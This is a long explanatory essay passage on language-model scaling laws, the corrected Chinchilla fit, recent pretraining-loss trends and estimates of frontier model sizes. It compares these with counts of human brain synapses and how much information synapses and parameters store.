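At the bottom of the valley, a small change in N makes no difference to L, so the derivative with respect to N is zero. Setting it to zero and multiplying through by N gives the compute-optimal condition:

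αA/N^α = βB/D^β

In other words, a model that is 1% larger has a size term about α percent smaller, but it has to train on about 1% fewer tokens, which makes the data term about β percent larger. At the best split, these two changes cancel. Solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The original constants give G = 1.3 and an exponent of 0.456, so the best model for that much compute would have about 41 billion parameters and train on 2.4 trillion tokens, or nearly 60 tokens per parameter. But Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, and their other two analyses supported that choice.

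### Epoch AI's replication

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI found the cause in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a published graph. The position of each dot gave a model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the loss. They then fitted the same formula to 240 of the recovered runs.

Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program stopped too soon. Such a program adjusts the constants step by step until its measure of error barely changes. They had averaged the error over all the runs when they should have added it up, which made the changes much smaller. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The same mistake explains why their range for the exponent on compute, 0.454 to 0.455, was so narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. The published paper also rounded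 β to 0.28, which by itself makes the data term 13% too large for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Constant | Original fit | Corrected fit | Standard error of corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

With the corrected constants, G is 0.12 and the exponent is 0.513. The same budget now gives 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, or about 18 tokens per parameter, which is very close to what Chinchilla used. At this split, the size term is 0.0803 and the data term is 0.0764. Each term multiplied by its exponent is 0.0279, as the condition requires.

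Because α and β are now nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes as the budget grows, so the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter works for models of very different sizes. The constants are much less certain than the ratio, and the standard error of B is more than half of B.

In the corrected formula, Gopher's size term is 0.050 and its data term is 0.132, so most of its avoidable loss came from training on too little text. The formula predicts a total loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, more than 7 points above Gopher.

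### Why developers train past the optimum

Many combinations of model size and training data give the same loss. The table shows how much text a model of each size would need to match Chinchilla's loss, according to the corrected formula.

| Parameters | Tokens needed | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute per token in use (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
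| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 7.7 × 10²³ | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 280 billion | 540 billion | 9.1 × 10²³ | 5.6 × 10¹¹ |

A larger model needs less text to reach the same loss because its size term is smaller, so its data term can be larger. The model with 280 billion parameters could reach Chinchilla's loss with about 40% of the text. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed this greater sample efficiency, and it is why people wonder whether the brain's size explains how little language it needs. But even an infinitely large model would need some minimum amount of text to match Chinchilla's loss, and a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never match it, however much text it was trained on.

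Developers often use more compute in training to get a model that needs less compute to run, and Besiroglu and colleagues point out that the formula can help them find the best balance. In the table, halving Chinchilla's size raises the training compute by about 30% and halves the compute for every token afterwards. The smaller model therefore uses less compute in total once it has processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for its users, which a popular model can easily do. Shrinking the model to 20 billion parameters more than triples the training compute, so it reduces the total only with much heavier use.

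Meta went much further with Llama 3. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) reports that the versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters were still improving after up to 15 trillion tokens. For the smaller model, that is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, more than 90 times the compute-optimal ratio. A developer may therefore depart from 20 to 1 because of what it expects to spend on running the model. Brains also need energy to run, so a ratio that leaves out the resources needed for use is an incomplete standard for them too.

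### Where the formula stops applying

The constants describe one kind of dense transformer trained on one mixture of text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues in which better text lowered the best number of tokens per parameter. Researchers also have to fit new laws for other architectures, including mixture-of-experts models, and these laws can work well. In *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, Liang (2026) describes how the Marin team published a predicted loss of 2.252 before training a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters. The finished model achieved a lower loss than predicted. Publishing the prediction in advance made this a stricter test than fitting a curve to existing models.

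The formula also assumes that every token is new. Hoffmann and colleagues had more text than they used to train their models, so they did not measure what a model gains from training on the same text twice. This matters for developers who are running out of text, and it makes the formula hard to apply to people, who hear the same words, stories and explanations many times.

Applying the formula to a model the size of the brain also requires extrapolating far beyond the models used to fit it. The largest model in the original fit had 16 billion parameters. The formula extrapolated successfully to Chinchilla, which is about four times as large, but the brain has 100 trillion synapses, more than 6,000 times the number of parameters in the largest fitted model. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a modified version on several sets of training runs. In the four tests that went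 far beyond the fitted range, the Chinchilla formula's errors were three to seven times as large as its errors within that range. The modified version reduced these larger errors by more than four fifths in one test but by only about 6% in another, so a better formula does not reliably solve the problem. Hoffmann and colleagues had already seen a slight bend in their results, which suggested that the best models at very large compute budgets would be smaller than a straight-line extrapolation implies.

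### The record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5

Developers rarely publish the losses of their frontier models, so for several years outsiders could not tell whether the trend was continuing. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published results for the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict a very large body of text, and that later methods mostly harness that intelligence. The post reports the results as log-perplexity, which is another name for cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.97 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely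 tokens.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 released models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

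Under the scaling law, the yearly fall in loss should instead get smaller if compute grows by the same factor each year. With the corrected constants, ten times the compute removes about a third of the avoidable loss. Starting from Chinchilla's 0.157, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.053 and the next by 0.035. So either OpenAI's compute or methods improved much faster in 2026 than before, or something is distorting the measurement.

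The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gw argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as the result of two years of research. The chart is consistent with this explanation, since the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. Anthropic's figures also support this explanation. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it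 had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

The size of the break is uncertain too. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI used a small sample of code and that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer cuts code into longer pieces, each piece is harder to predict, and an uncorrected chart would understate the rate of progress around 2024.

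The chart plots loss against date, so even a perfect measurement would not test the scaling law directly. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the chart as evidence that pretraining is still improving but would like to see loss plotted against training compute. Without that plot, nobody outside the company can separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods.

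Loss and ability have not moved together, which also bears on the practical claim that lower loss brings new abilities. OpenAI's models became far more capable between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while their loss barely fell. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which the scaling laws do not cover. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. He sees this as a drawback of using loss to decide when to slow AI development. At Anthropic, large-scale reinforcement learning also greatly raised models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and left the loss almost unchanged.

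In 2026 the mismatch reversed. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows a break that matches the one in OpenAI's loss. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as a long chain of working, and that the balance between this skill and raw prediction has varied across OpenAI's models. This tentative idea would explain why ability could rise steadily while the loss first stalled and then fell quickly.

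In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress is not reflected in the loss. The study used open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. When the loss of the underlying base model stayed the same, scores on the Epoch index still rose over time, about 52% as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured the loss on code, web pages or other text. If it also holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a scaling law for pretraining accounts for only about half of the recent progress.

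## Counting the brain's synapses and the parameters of frontier models

The figures of 100 trillion synapses for the brain and 5 trillion parameters for a frontier model are both estimates. Nobody has counted the synapses of a whole human brain, so neuroscientists estimate the total from small pieces of tissue. The companies with the best closed models keep the models' sizes secret, so outsiders estimate them from each model's speed, cost and breadth of knowledge.

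### Neurons

The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from the 2009 count of cell nuclei by Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues. *All brains are made of this* explains that their method works because detergent breaks open the cells but leaves the nuclei whole. About 16 billion of the neurons, or 19%, are in the cerebral cortex, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Most of the others are in the cerebellum.

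The estimate of 86 billion neurons comes from the brains of four men aged 50 to 71. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) reconstructs the four individual counts from the published statistics as about 79, 80, 90 and 95 billion. With so few brains, the 95% confidence interval for the male average is wide, from 73 to 99 billion. A second group used the same method on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The women were older and had lighter brains, but Goriely finds no convincing explanation for the difference. No known study supports the older figure of 100 billion, which many people still quote.

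Researchers can also count neurons by stereology, which samples thin slices of intact tissue without assuming anything about the shape or size of the cells. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) reports that the neocortex had between 14.7 and 32 billion neurons in a sample of 94 Danes, so healthy people can differ by a factor of two. It also cites a study of 19 men that found 109 billion granule cells in the cerebellum, more than Azevedo and colleagues found in the whole brain.

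That disagreement matters little for a comparison with AI models, because granule cells have so few synapses. At five each, 109 billion granule cells would receive only about half a trillion connections. The cerebellum also has about 28 million Purkinje cells, which would add only 5.6 trillion even if each had the maximum of 200,000 synapses. So the cerebellum probably has just a few percent of the brain's synapses, despite having most of its neurons, and the total depends mainly on the cortex.

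### How researchers count synapses

*Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) contains the most careful count. The researchers randomly chose one hemisphere of each brain and divided its neocortex into four regions. They measured the volume of each region by point counting, laying a grid of points over slices cut at regular intervals. They calculated the region's area in each slice from the number of points that landed on it, then multiplied the total area by the distance between slices to get the volume.

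They then measured the number of synapses per cubic millimetre with an electron microscope. Large synapses appear too often in a single thin section because the cut is more likely to pass through them. DeFelipe, Marco and colleagues, in *Estimation of the number of synapses in the cerebral cortex*, compare two ways to correct for this. One divides the number of synapses per unit of area by their average size. The other, the disector, uses two parallel sections a known distance apart and counts only the synapses visible in one but not the other, so each synapse counts once whatever its size. The 2001 study used the disector and multiplied the synapse density in each region by the region's volume.

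Five young men had an average of 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex alone, with a standard deviation of 17%, or about 28 trillion. Applying Goriely's calculation for neurons to these figures gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 130 to 200 trillion for the average young man. The researchers also checked whether synapses disappear between death and the preservation of the tissue. In a dog, a cow and three pigs, synapse density was 3.9% lower after a two-day delay, a difference within the range of chance.

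This interval covers only the differences between the five brains. It leaves out errors that would affect all of them, such as tissue shrinkage during preparation, which packs the synapses closer together. Walløe and colleagues warn that stereologists have to correct for this shrinkage.

### Where 100, 150 and 200 to 300 trillion come from

The figure of 150 trillion synapses is for the neocortex, although people often quote it for the whole brain. It appears in Pakkenberg, Pelvig and colleagues' *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003), which summarizes stereological work. The neurologist David Drachman, in a much-quoted sentence reproduced in BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*, gives 20 billion neocortical neurons with 7,000 connections each, or 140 trillion in total. But BioNumbers lists the 2003 paper as Drachman's primary source, so the two figures are not independent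 evidence.

Drachman's figure of 7,000 synapses per neuron has also led to a larger error. AI Impacts found that Wikipedia had applied it to all 100 billion neurons in the brain to get a total of 700 trillion synapses. Most of those neurons are granule cells, which have far fewer than 7,000 synapses each.

The figure of 100 trillion is harder to trace. AI Impacts suspects that it comes from rounding the count for the neocortex and assuming that the rest of the brain adds little. Multiplying 100 billion neurons by an average of 1,000 synapses also gives 100 trillion, but AI Impacts derived that average from estimates of the total, so the multiplication can't confirm the total. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* also gives a figure of 100 trillion, but for spines in the human cortex. Spines are small bumps on a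 neuron's branches where many synapses form, though others form elsewhere on the cell. 100 trillion is probably too low for the whole brain, since the neocortex alone seems to have more synapses than that.

The range of 200 to 300 trillion synapses rounds AI Impacts' estimate for the whole brain, 180 to 320 trillion. AI Impacts knew of no convincing counts outside the cortex, so it scaled up the neocortex's 140 trillion in two ways. The low end assumes that synapses are spread evenly through the brain's volume. The neocortex takes up about 80% of that volume, so the whole brain would have about 1.3 times as many synapses. The high end assumes that synapses are proportional to energy use. The neocortex uses 44% of the brain's energy, so the whole brain would have 2.3 times as many.

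The lower factor, 1.3, looks more plausible. The higher one would require the fifth of the brain outside the neocortex to have about five times the neocortex's density of synapses, but the cerebellum, which takes up much of that space, seems to have rather few synapses. Multiplying the 2001 count by 1.3 gives about 210 trillion.

The density is less certain than the 2001 study suggests. Textbook figures for the cortex range from 60 to 240 trillion synapses, and *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, a computer simulation, uses a density of 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre. At that density, the neocortex volumes that Walløe and colleagues report, 514 cubic centimetres for men and 437 for women, would contain about 340 and 290 trillion synapses, roughly twice the 2001 count. Multiplying the figure for men by 1.3 gives about 440 trillion for the whole brain.

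Estimates that multiply neurons by synapses per neuron also depend on which connections are counted. Each synapse joins two neurons, so counting every neuron's incoming and outgoing connections includes each synapse twice. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product for this reason, but an estimate that counts only incoming connections needs no halving. A reasonable working figure for an adult brain is therefore 200 trillion synapses, though the true number could easily be half or twice that.

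### Models with published sizes

The sizes of open-weight models are known exactly, because anyone can count their parameters. The largest open-weight model in Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a study of how much language models know, is DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters. Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, are next, with about 1 trillion each. The working figure for the human brain gives about 125 synapses for every parameter in DeepSeek V4 Pro.

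These are total counts, and all three are mixture-of-experts models. In Li's sample, such models mostly have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, though their totals vary much more. A model at the top of that range has about one active parameter for every 5,000 synapses in the brain.

### Estimating a closed model from its speed and price

To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory, which it can do only at a limited speed. Suppose a company's servers can read 20 trillion bytes a second and store each parameter in one byte. If a user sees 100 tokens a second, the servers can read at most 200 billion bytes for each token, so the model can have at most about 200 billion active parameters. Price gives a second clue to the model's size, because a company that wants to cover its costs can't charge much less than it spends on running the hardware.

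Both clues depend on things outsiders can't see. If the company stores each parameter in half a byte, the limit in the example doubles to 400 billion. Servers also process many users' requests in batches, which makes each token cheaper but can slow replies. The price includes an unknown profit or loss. Li puts the uncertainty of such estimates at a factor of more than two. Speed is also better evidence of the number of active parameters than of the total, since parameters not used for a token take up memory but don't have to be read.

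Epoch AI's database of models assigns confidence grades to its figures, including parameter counts. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the data, explains that a "confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31, each with 90% confidence. The 90% range for a speculative estimate of 5 trillion parameters is therefore about 160 billion to 155 trillion.

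### Estimating it from what the model knows

Li, the chief scientist of the AI assistant company Pine AI, tried a different approach in April 2026. A model can't work out an obscure fact, such as the year a small museum opened, the way it can work out a sum. It has to store such facts in its parameters, and each parameter can hold only a limited amount. So the number of obscure facts a model can reproduce should give a rough idea of its size.

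Li put together 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, from those that nearly every model answers correctly to those that almost none do. An easy one asks for the capital of Norway, and a very hard one asks which country Tadekho Hill is in (Canada). GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, mostly easy ones. Another 557 came from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and 345 asked about the work of individual computer scientists. Li wrote the remaining 97 or took them from earlier versions of the test.

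Six models of increasing size determined the tiers. The smallest had half a billion parameters, the fifth was Kimi K2.5 and the sixth was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is secret. A question went into the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth model answered it correctly and the third did not. The seventh tier was for questions that all six got wrong.

A correct answer earned one point and a refusal earned nothing, while a wrong answer cost a point, to discourage guessing. For the questions about researchers, a model could also earn half a point by naming the right field without any supporting detail. Li averaged the scores within each tier and then across the tiers, and fitted a line to the results of 89 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

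score = 0.147 × log₁₀(N) + 0.132

Here N is the total number of parameters in billions. The line accounted for 92% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.917). When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.59. Li then used the formula in reverse to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores, which gave 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6 and 720 billion for GPT-4o.

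Estimating a model's size from its score magnifies small errors. According to the formula, doubling a model's size raises its score by only 4.4 percentage points, so a scoring rule that shifts a model's score by 4.4 points relative to the line doubles or halves its estimated size.

### The re-analysis

In the LessWrong post *Sanity-checking “Incompressible Knowledge Probes”* (2026), Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and found two serious problems. The first was that the code raised negative scores to zero, although Li's paper stated that they stayed negative. Such scores can occur on the hard tiers when a model guesses a lot, because wrong answers are penalized.

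The floor helped small models most, because they guess more. It raised the average score of models with under 1 billion parameters from about −39% to about 5%, while models with more than 500 billion parameters went from 51% to 57%. This made the line too flat, so that ten times the parameters seemed to add about 15 points to the score when it should have added 28. On a flatter line, a small difference in score corresponds to a larger difference in parameter count, which is why the estimates for the best closed models came out so high.

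The other problem was bad questions. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, most of them in the harder tiers. A quarter of the researchers shared a name with another scientist with a significant number of citations. One question asked which country Cape Simpson is in, and the expected answer was "Greenland", but there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica.

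Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion and put Claude Opus 4.7 at about 1.1 trillion. Removing the floor also made the estimates less certain, lowering the R² to 0.815 and raising the factor that sets the width of the 90% range from 3.0 to 5.7. Benjamin and Lawrence see the sixfold drop as evidence that the method is too sensitive to scoring choices, and they don't regard 1.5 trillion as a confident estimate of GPT-5.5's size.

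Some of Li's results survived. Recall still rose steadily with the logarithm of size, and models of the same size released between 2023 and 2026 recalled about the same number of obscure facts. The second result matters for the method because a line fitted to older models would be misleading if newer ones stored more facts per parameter. Total parameters still predicted recall better than active ones. A mixture-of-experts model with about 600 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, recalled about as much as a dense model with 600 billion. But the advantage of total counts is smaller than it first appeared, partly because the active counts in the sample vary too little to predict much.

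### Li's revised estimates

Li has since revised the study and thanked the two critics. The new version drops 89 ambiguous questions, uses 93 open-weight models and no longer penalises wrong answers, so scores can't fall below zero and the floor has no effect. The new estimates are about 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 (90% range 1.5 to 15.1 trillion) and 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5 (1.1 to 11.2 trillion).

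The remaining disagreement with the re-analysis is mostly about the penalty. When Li restores the original penalty and leaves out the floor, the estimate for GPT-5.5 falls to 1.5 trillion parameters again, and doubling the penalty lowers it to just under 1 trillion. Li prefers no penalty because that leaves researchers nothing to adjust and because, without the floor, larger penalties make the line fit worse. These are good reasons to prefer 4.7 trillion to 1.5 trillion, but they don't justify much confidence in the higher estimate.

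Without a penalty for wrong answers, a model that declines to answer scores no better than one that answers wrongly, so a model that declines questions it could answer correctly gets a low size estimate. Claude Opus 4.5 is estimated at 892 billion parameters and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals in the later models and treats such estimates as lower bounds.

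The method is also least reliable for the largest models. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and the Kimi models reach a trillion parameters, so few data points support the line in the range where the best closed models probably lie. When DeepSeek V4 Pro answers without reasoning first, the formula estimates its size at about a tenth of the true figure. The formula also assumes that all developers train on roughly similar text, so it would overestimate the size of a model whose developer had collected more pages about obscure museums and computer scientists.

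Other figures have even less evidence to support them. Some people online put Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 10 trillion parameters, but Anthropic has not confirmed this. Patel's unsourced figure of 5 trillion for frontier models is close to Li's new estimate for GPT-5.5, but this may be a coincidence.

### Brain-to-model ratios

The table pairs estimates for the brain with estimates for models, starting with the assumptions that give the smallest gap between the two. For convenience, it counts one synapse as one parameter.

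| Synapses in the brain | Parameters in the model | Synapses per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion (the common round number) | 15.1 trillion (GPT-5.5, top of Li's revised range) | 7 |
| 100 trillion | 5 trillion (Patel's figure for frontier models) | 20 |
| 210 trillion (the 2001 neocortex count × 1.3) | 10 trillion (Claude Mythos, unofficial) | 21 |
| 210 trillion | 4.7 trillion (GPT-5.5, Li's revised estimate) | 45 |
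| 210 trillion | 1.6 trillion (DeepSeek V4 Pro, published) | 130 |
| 440 trillion (the simulation's density × 1.3) | 1.5 trillion (GPT-5.5, re-analysis) | 290 |
| 210 trillion | 40 billion (active parameters, upper end of the usual range) | 5,300 |

In every row, the brain has more synapses than the model has parameters. The ratio of synapses to total parameters ranges from 7 to 290, and more of that range comes from the parameter counts than from the synapse counts. The synapse counts differ by a factor of about four, while the estimates for GPT-5.5 alone differ by a factor of ten because OpenAI has not published the model's parameter count.

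## Why a synapse is not a parameter

All these ratios count one synapse as one parameter. The ratio for DeepSeek V4 Pro is 125 to 1, but it can rise above 10,000 to 1 or fall below 10 to 1, depending on which difference between brains and models one corrects for.

### How much a synapse can store

Larger synapses are stronger, so researchers can estimate a synapse's strength from its size. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used this to measure how precisely a brain sets the strength of a synapse. They used electron-microscope images to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus a few thousandths of a millimetre across, and looked for places where one neuron's fibre formed two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in a pair have the same history of signals, so if learning set strengths perfectly,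 they would be the same size. The standard deviation within a pair was typically about 8% of the average, while sizes across the block varied by a factor of 60. That range has room for about 26 sizes that an observer could tell apart 69% of the time, so a synapse's size can hold about log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits.

The estimate comes from only about 20 pairs. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the original block with a different method and found 24 distinguishable sizes, give or take about five. Each synapse would hold 4.59 bits if all 24 sizes were equally common, but they aren't, which lowers the figure to 4.1. The two results agree well, but they come from the same piece of tissue, so they can't show that synapses elsewhere in the brain, or in people, are equally precise.

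Synapses are also unreliable. A weak one may release neurotransmitter in response to only one spike in ten. Bartol and colleagues calculate that such a synapse would have to average its activity over about 1,300 spikes to settle on a size this precisely, which takes 22 minutes at one spike per second. At 0.3 spikes per second, closer to the average for the whole brain, it would take more than an hour. Reading the strength back out requires the same averaging. A neuron can average over many synapses at once, but a single spike gives it far less than 4.7 bits about any one of them.

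### How much a parameter can store

A parameter often takes up 16 bits of computer memory, but training fills only some of that space with useful information. To measure how much, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They chose the details at random, so they knew how much information each contained. For example, a birthday drawn from 67,200 possible dates contains log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits. Models trained on each fact about 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their size or shape, so one such birthday takes up about eight parameters. Models trained on each fact only 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter.

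These conditions are favourable because the text contained only facts worth learning. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven times as much worthless text and showed the model each useful fact 100 times, its capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. When they marked the useful text with a special token, as a web address might, capacity fell by only a factor of 2.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings of tokens instead of biographies. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The researchers measured how much better a trained model could compress the strings it had seen, and the total saving levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A similar experiment with random labels, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), gave only 0.78 bits per parameter, so the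 result depends a good deal on the set-up.

### Both sides in bits

At 4.7 bits per synapse, 200 trillion synapses hold 940 trillion bits, or about 118 terabytes. At 2 bits per parameter, DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters hold 3.2 trillion bits, or 0.4 terabytes. The ratio of bits is about 290 to 1, more than twice the ratio of synapses to parameters.

But this calculation mixes two kinds of capacity. An observer with an electron microscope could read 4.7 bits from a synapse, while a model can recall 2 bits per parameter. The model's equivalent of the 4.7 bits is the 16 bits that a memory chip holds for each parameter. The brain's equivalent of the 2 bits would be the information a person can recall per synapse, which nobody has measured.

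Theorists have calculated how much information simple models of memory can recall per synapse. In the Willshaw network, every synapse is either on or off. To link two patterns of activity, the network switches on the synapses between the neurons active in the first pattern and those active in the second. If it stores too many pairs, so many synapses are on that it can no longer tell the patterns apart. The network can recall at most 0.69 bits per synapse. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points to similarly low limits for other biologically plausible models, even if synaptic strengths could be infinitely precise. A brain with a better learning rule than these models could recall more.

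| Bits per synapse | Bits per parameter | Brain's total divided by DeepSeek V4 Pro's |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7 (visible under a microscope) | 2 (facts recalled) | 290 |
| 4.7 (visible under a microscope) | 3.6 (random strings memorised) | 160 |
| 4.7 (visible under a microscope) | 16 (computer memory used) | 37 |
| 0.69 (recalled by a Willshaw network) | 2 (facts recalled) | 43 |
| 0.69 (recalled by a Willshaw network) | 3.6 (random strings memorised) | 24 |

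In the last three rows, synapses and parameters are measured the same way, and the ratio is three to five times lower than in the raw counts. The popular claim that a synapse holds more than a parameter therefore depends on measuring the two differently.

None of these totals measures how much a person has stored. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* describes a calculation by Zheng and Meister, who multiply 100 trillion synapses by 5 bits and treat the product, 500 trillion bits, as an upper bound on storage. They also estimate that human behaviour, from typing to solving a Rubik's cube, involves about 10 bits per second, while the light receptors of one eye put out about 1.6 billion bits per second. A brain would fill up in less than four days at the eye's rate, but thirty years at the rate of behaviour would use about one part in 50,000 of the space.

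### Information in the wiring

A brain also stores information in which neurons are connected. Suppose a neuron can connect to 10 of its 100 neighbours. There are about 17 trillion ways to pick those 10, which amounts to 44 bits, or 4.4 bits per connection. If each connection could also take one of four strengths, that would add 2 bits per connection. The layers of a standard transformer can't store information this way, because every node in one layer connects to every node in the next. Training can effectively remove a connection by pushing its weight to zero, but the measurements of bits per parameter already include that.

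The wiring adds more information if each neuron can reach more of the others. A column of cortex with 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses has ten possible connections for every actual one, so the wiring holds about log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits per synapse. If any neuron in the brain could connect to any other, the wiring would hold about 25 bits per synapse. The lower figure is more realistic, since a neuron would have to grow new branches to reach distant neurons. Adding 3.3 bits to the 4.7 for strength gives 8 bits per synapse, which widens the gap by a factor of 1.7.

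*Structural Synaptic Plasticity* argues that synaptic strengths may hold negligible information compared with the wiring. In its model, unused synapses disappear and new ones form elsewhere, so over time synapses end up where they are needed to store memories. Imaging of living animals supports the basic mechanism by showing that some spines on adult neurons appear or vanish within weeks. However, wiring counts as memory only if experience shaped it. Genes and chance determine many of a neuron's connections, and nobody knows what share learning determines.

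### Computation inside a neuron

An artificial node does little more than add up its inputs, but a real neuron receives them along branches called dendrites, where neighbouring inputs can amplify each other before the signal reaches the cell body. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, tested how complicated this makes a neuron. They took a detailed computer simulation of a large neuron from rat cortex, gave it 1,278 synapses, sent in random patterns of spikes and recorded when it fired. They then trained artificial networks to predict the neuron's output from the same input, millisecond by millisecond.

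Closely imitating the simulated neuron took a network of five to eight layers. The best-known example has seven layers of 128 units each. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which let more current through when their part of the dendrite is already active. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer could imitate the neuron well.

Using this result to convert synapses into parameters would give the brain a much larger parameter count. The first layer of the seven-layer network connects 1,278 inputs to 128 units, which takes about 164,000 weights for each millisecond of input that its filters cover. That is at least 128 weights per synapse, enough to raise the ratio from 125 to 16,000.

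But the number of weights needed to imitate a neuron is a poor measure of how much the neuron learns. Most of those weights describe the physics of the cell, which is much the same in every neuron of that type. A network trained to reproduce every fluctuation of a transistor's voltage would also need many weights, even though the transistor only switches on and off in a computer. The simulated neuron has only 1,278 synapses that learning can adjust, however complicated the rule for combining its inputs.

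Thought may not depend on all the behaviour the network had to reproduce, either. If other neurons respond mainly to how often a cell fires, much of the detail in a prediction accurate to the millisecond makes no difference to them. The test also measures only how many artificial units it takes to imitate a neuron, not the reverse. An artificial connection multiplies two numbers to several decimal places, and it would probably take many real neurons to do that as accurately.

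A more modest interpretation is that each branch of a dendrite acts as a small unit, so that a neuron resembles a two-layer network. A neuron with a few dozen branches and several thousand synapses would then have only about 1% more adjustable numbers than synapses. The branches would make neurons better at computing without adding much to the brain's parameter count.

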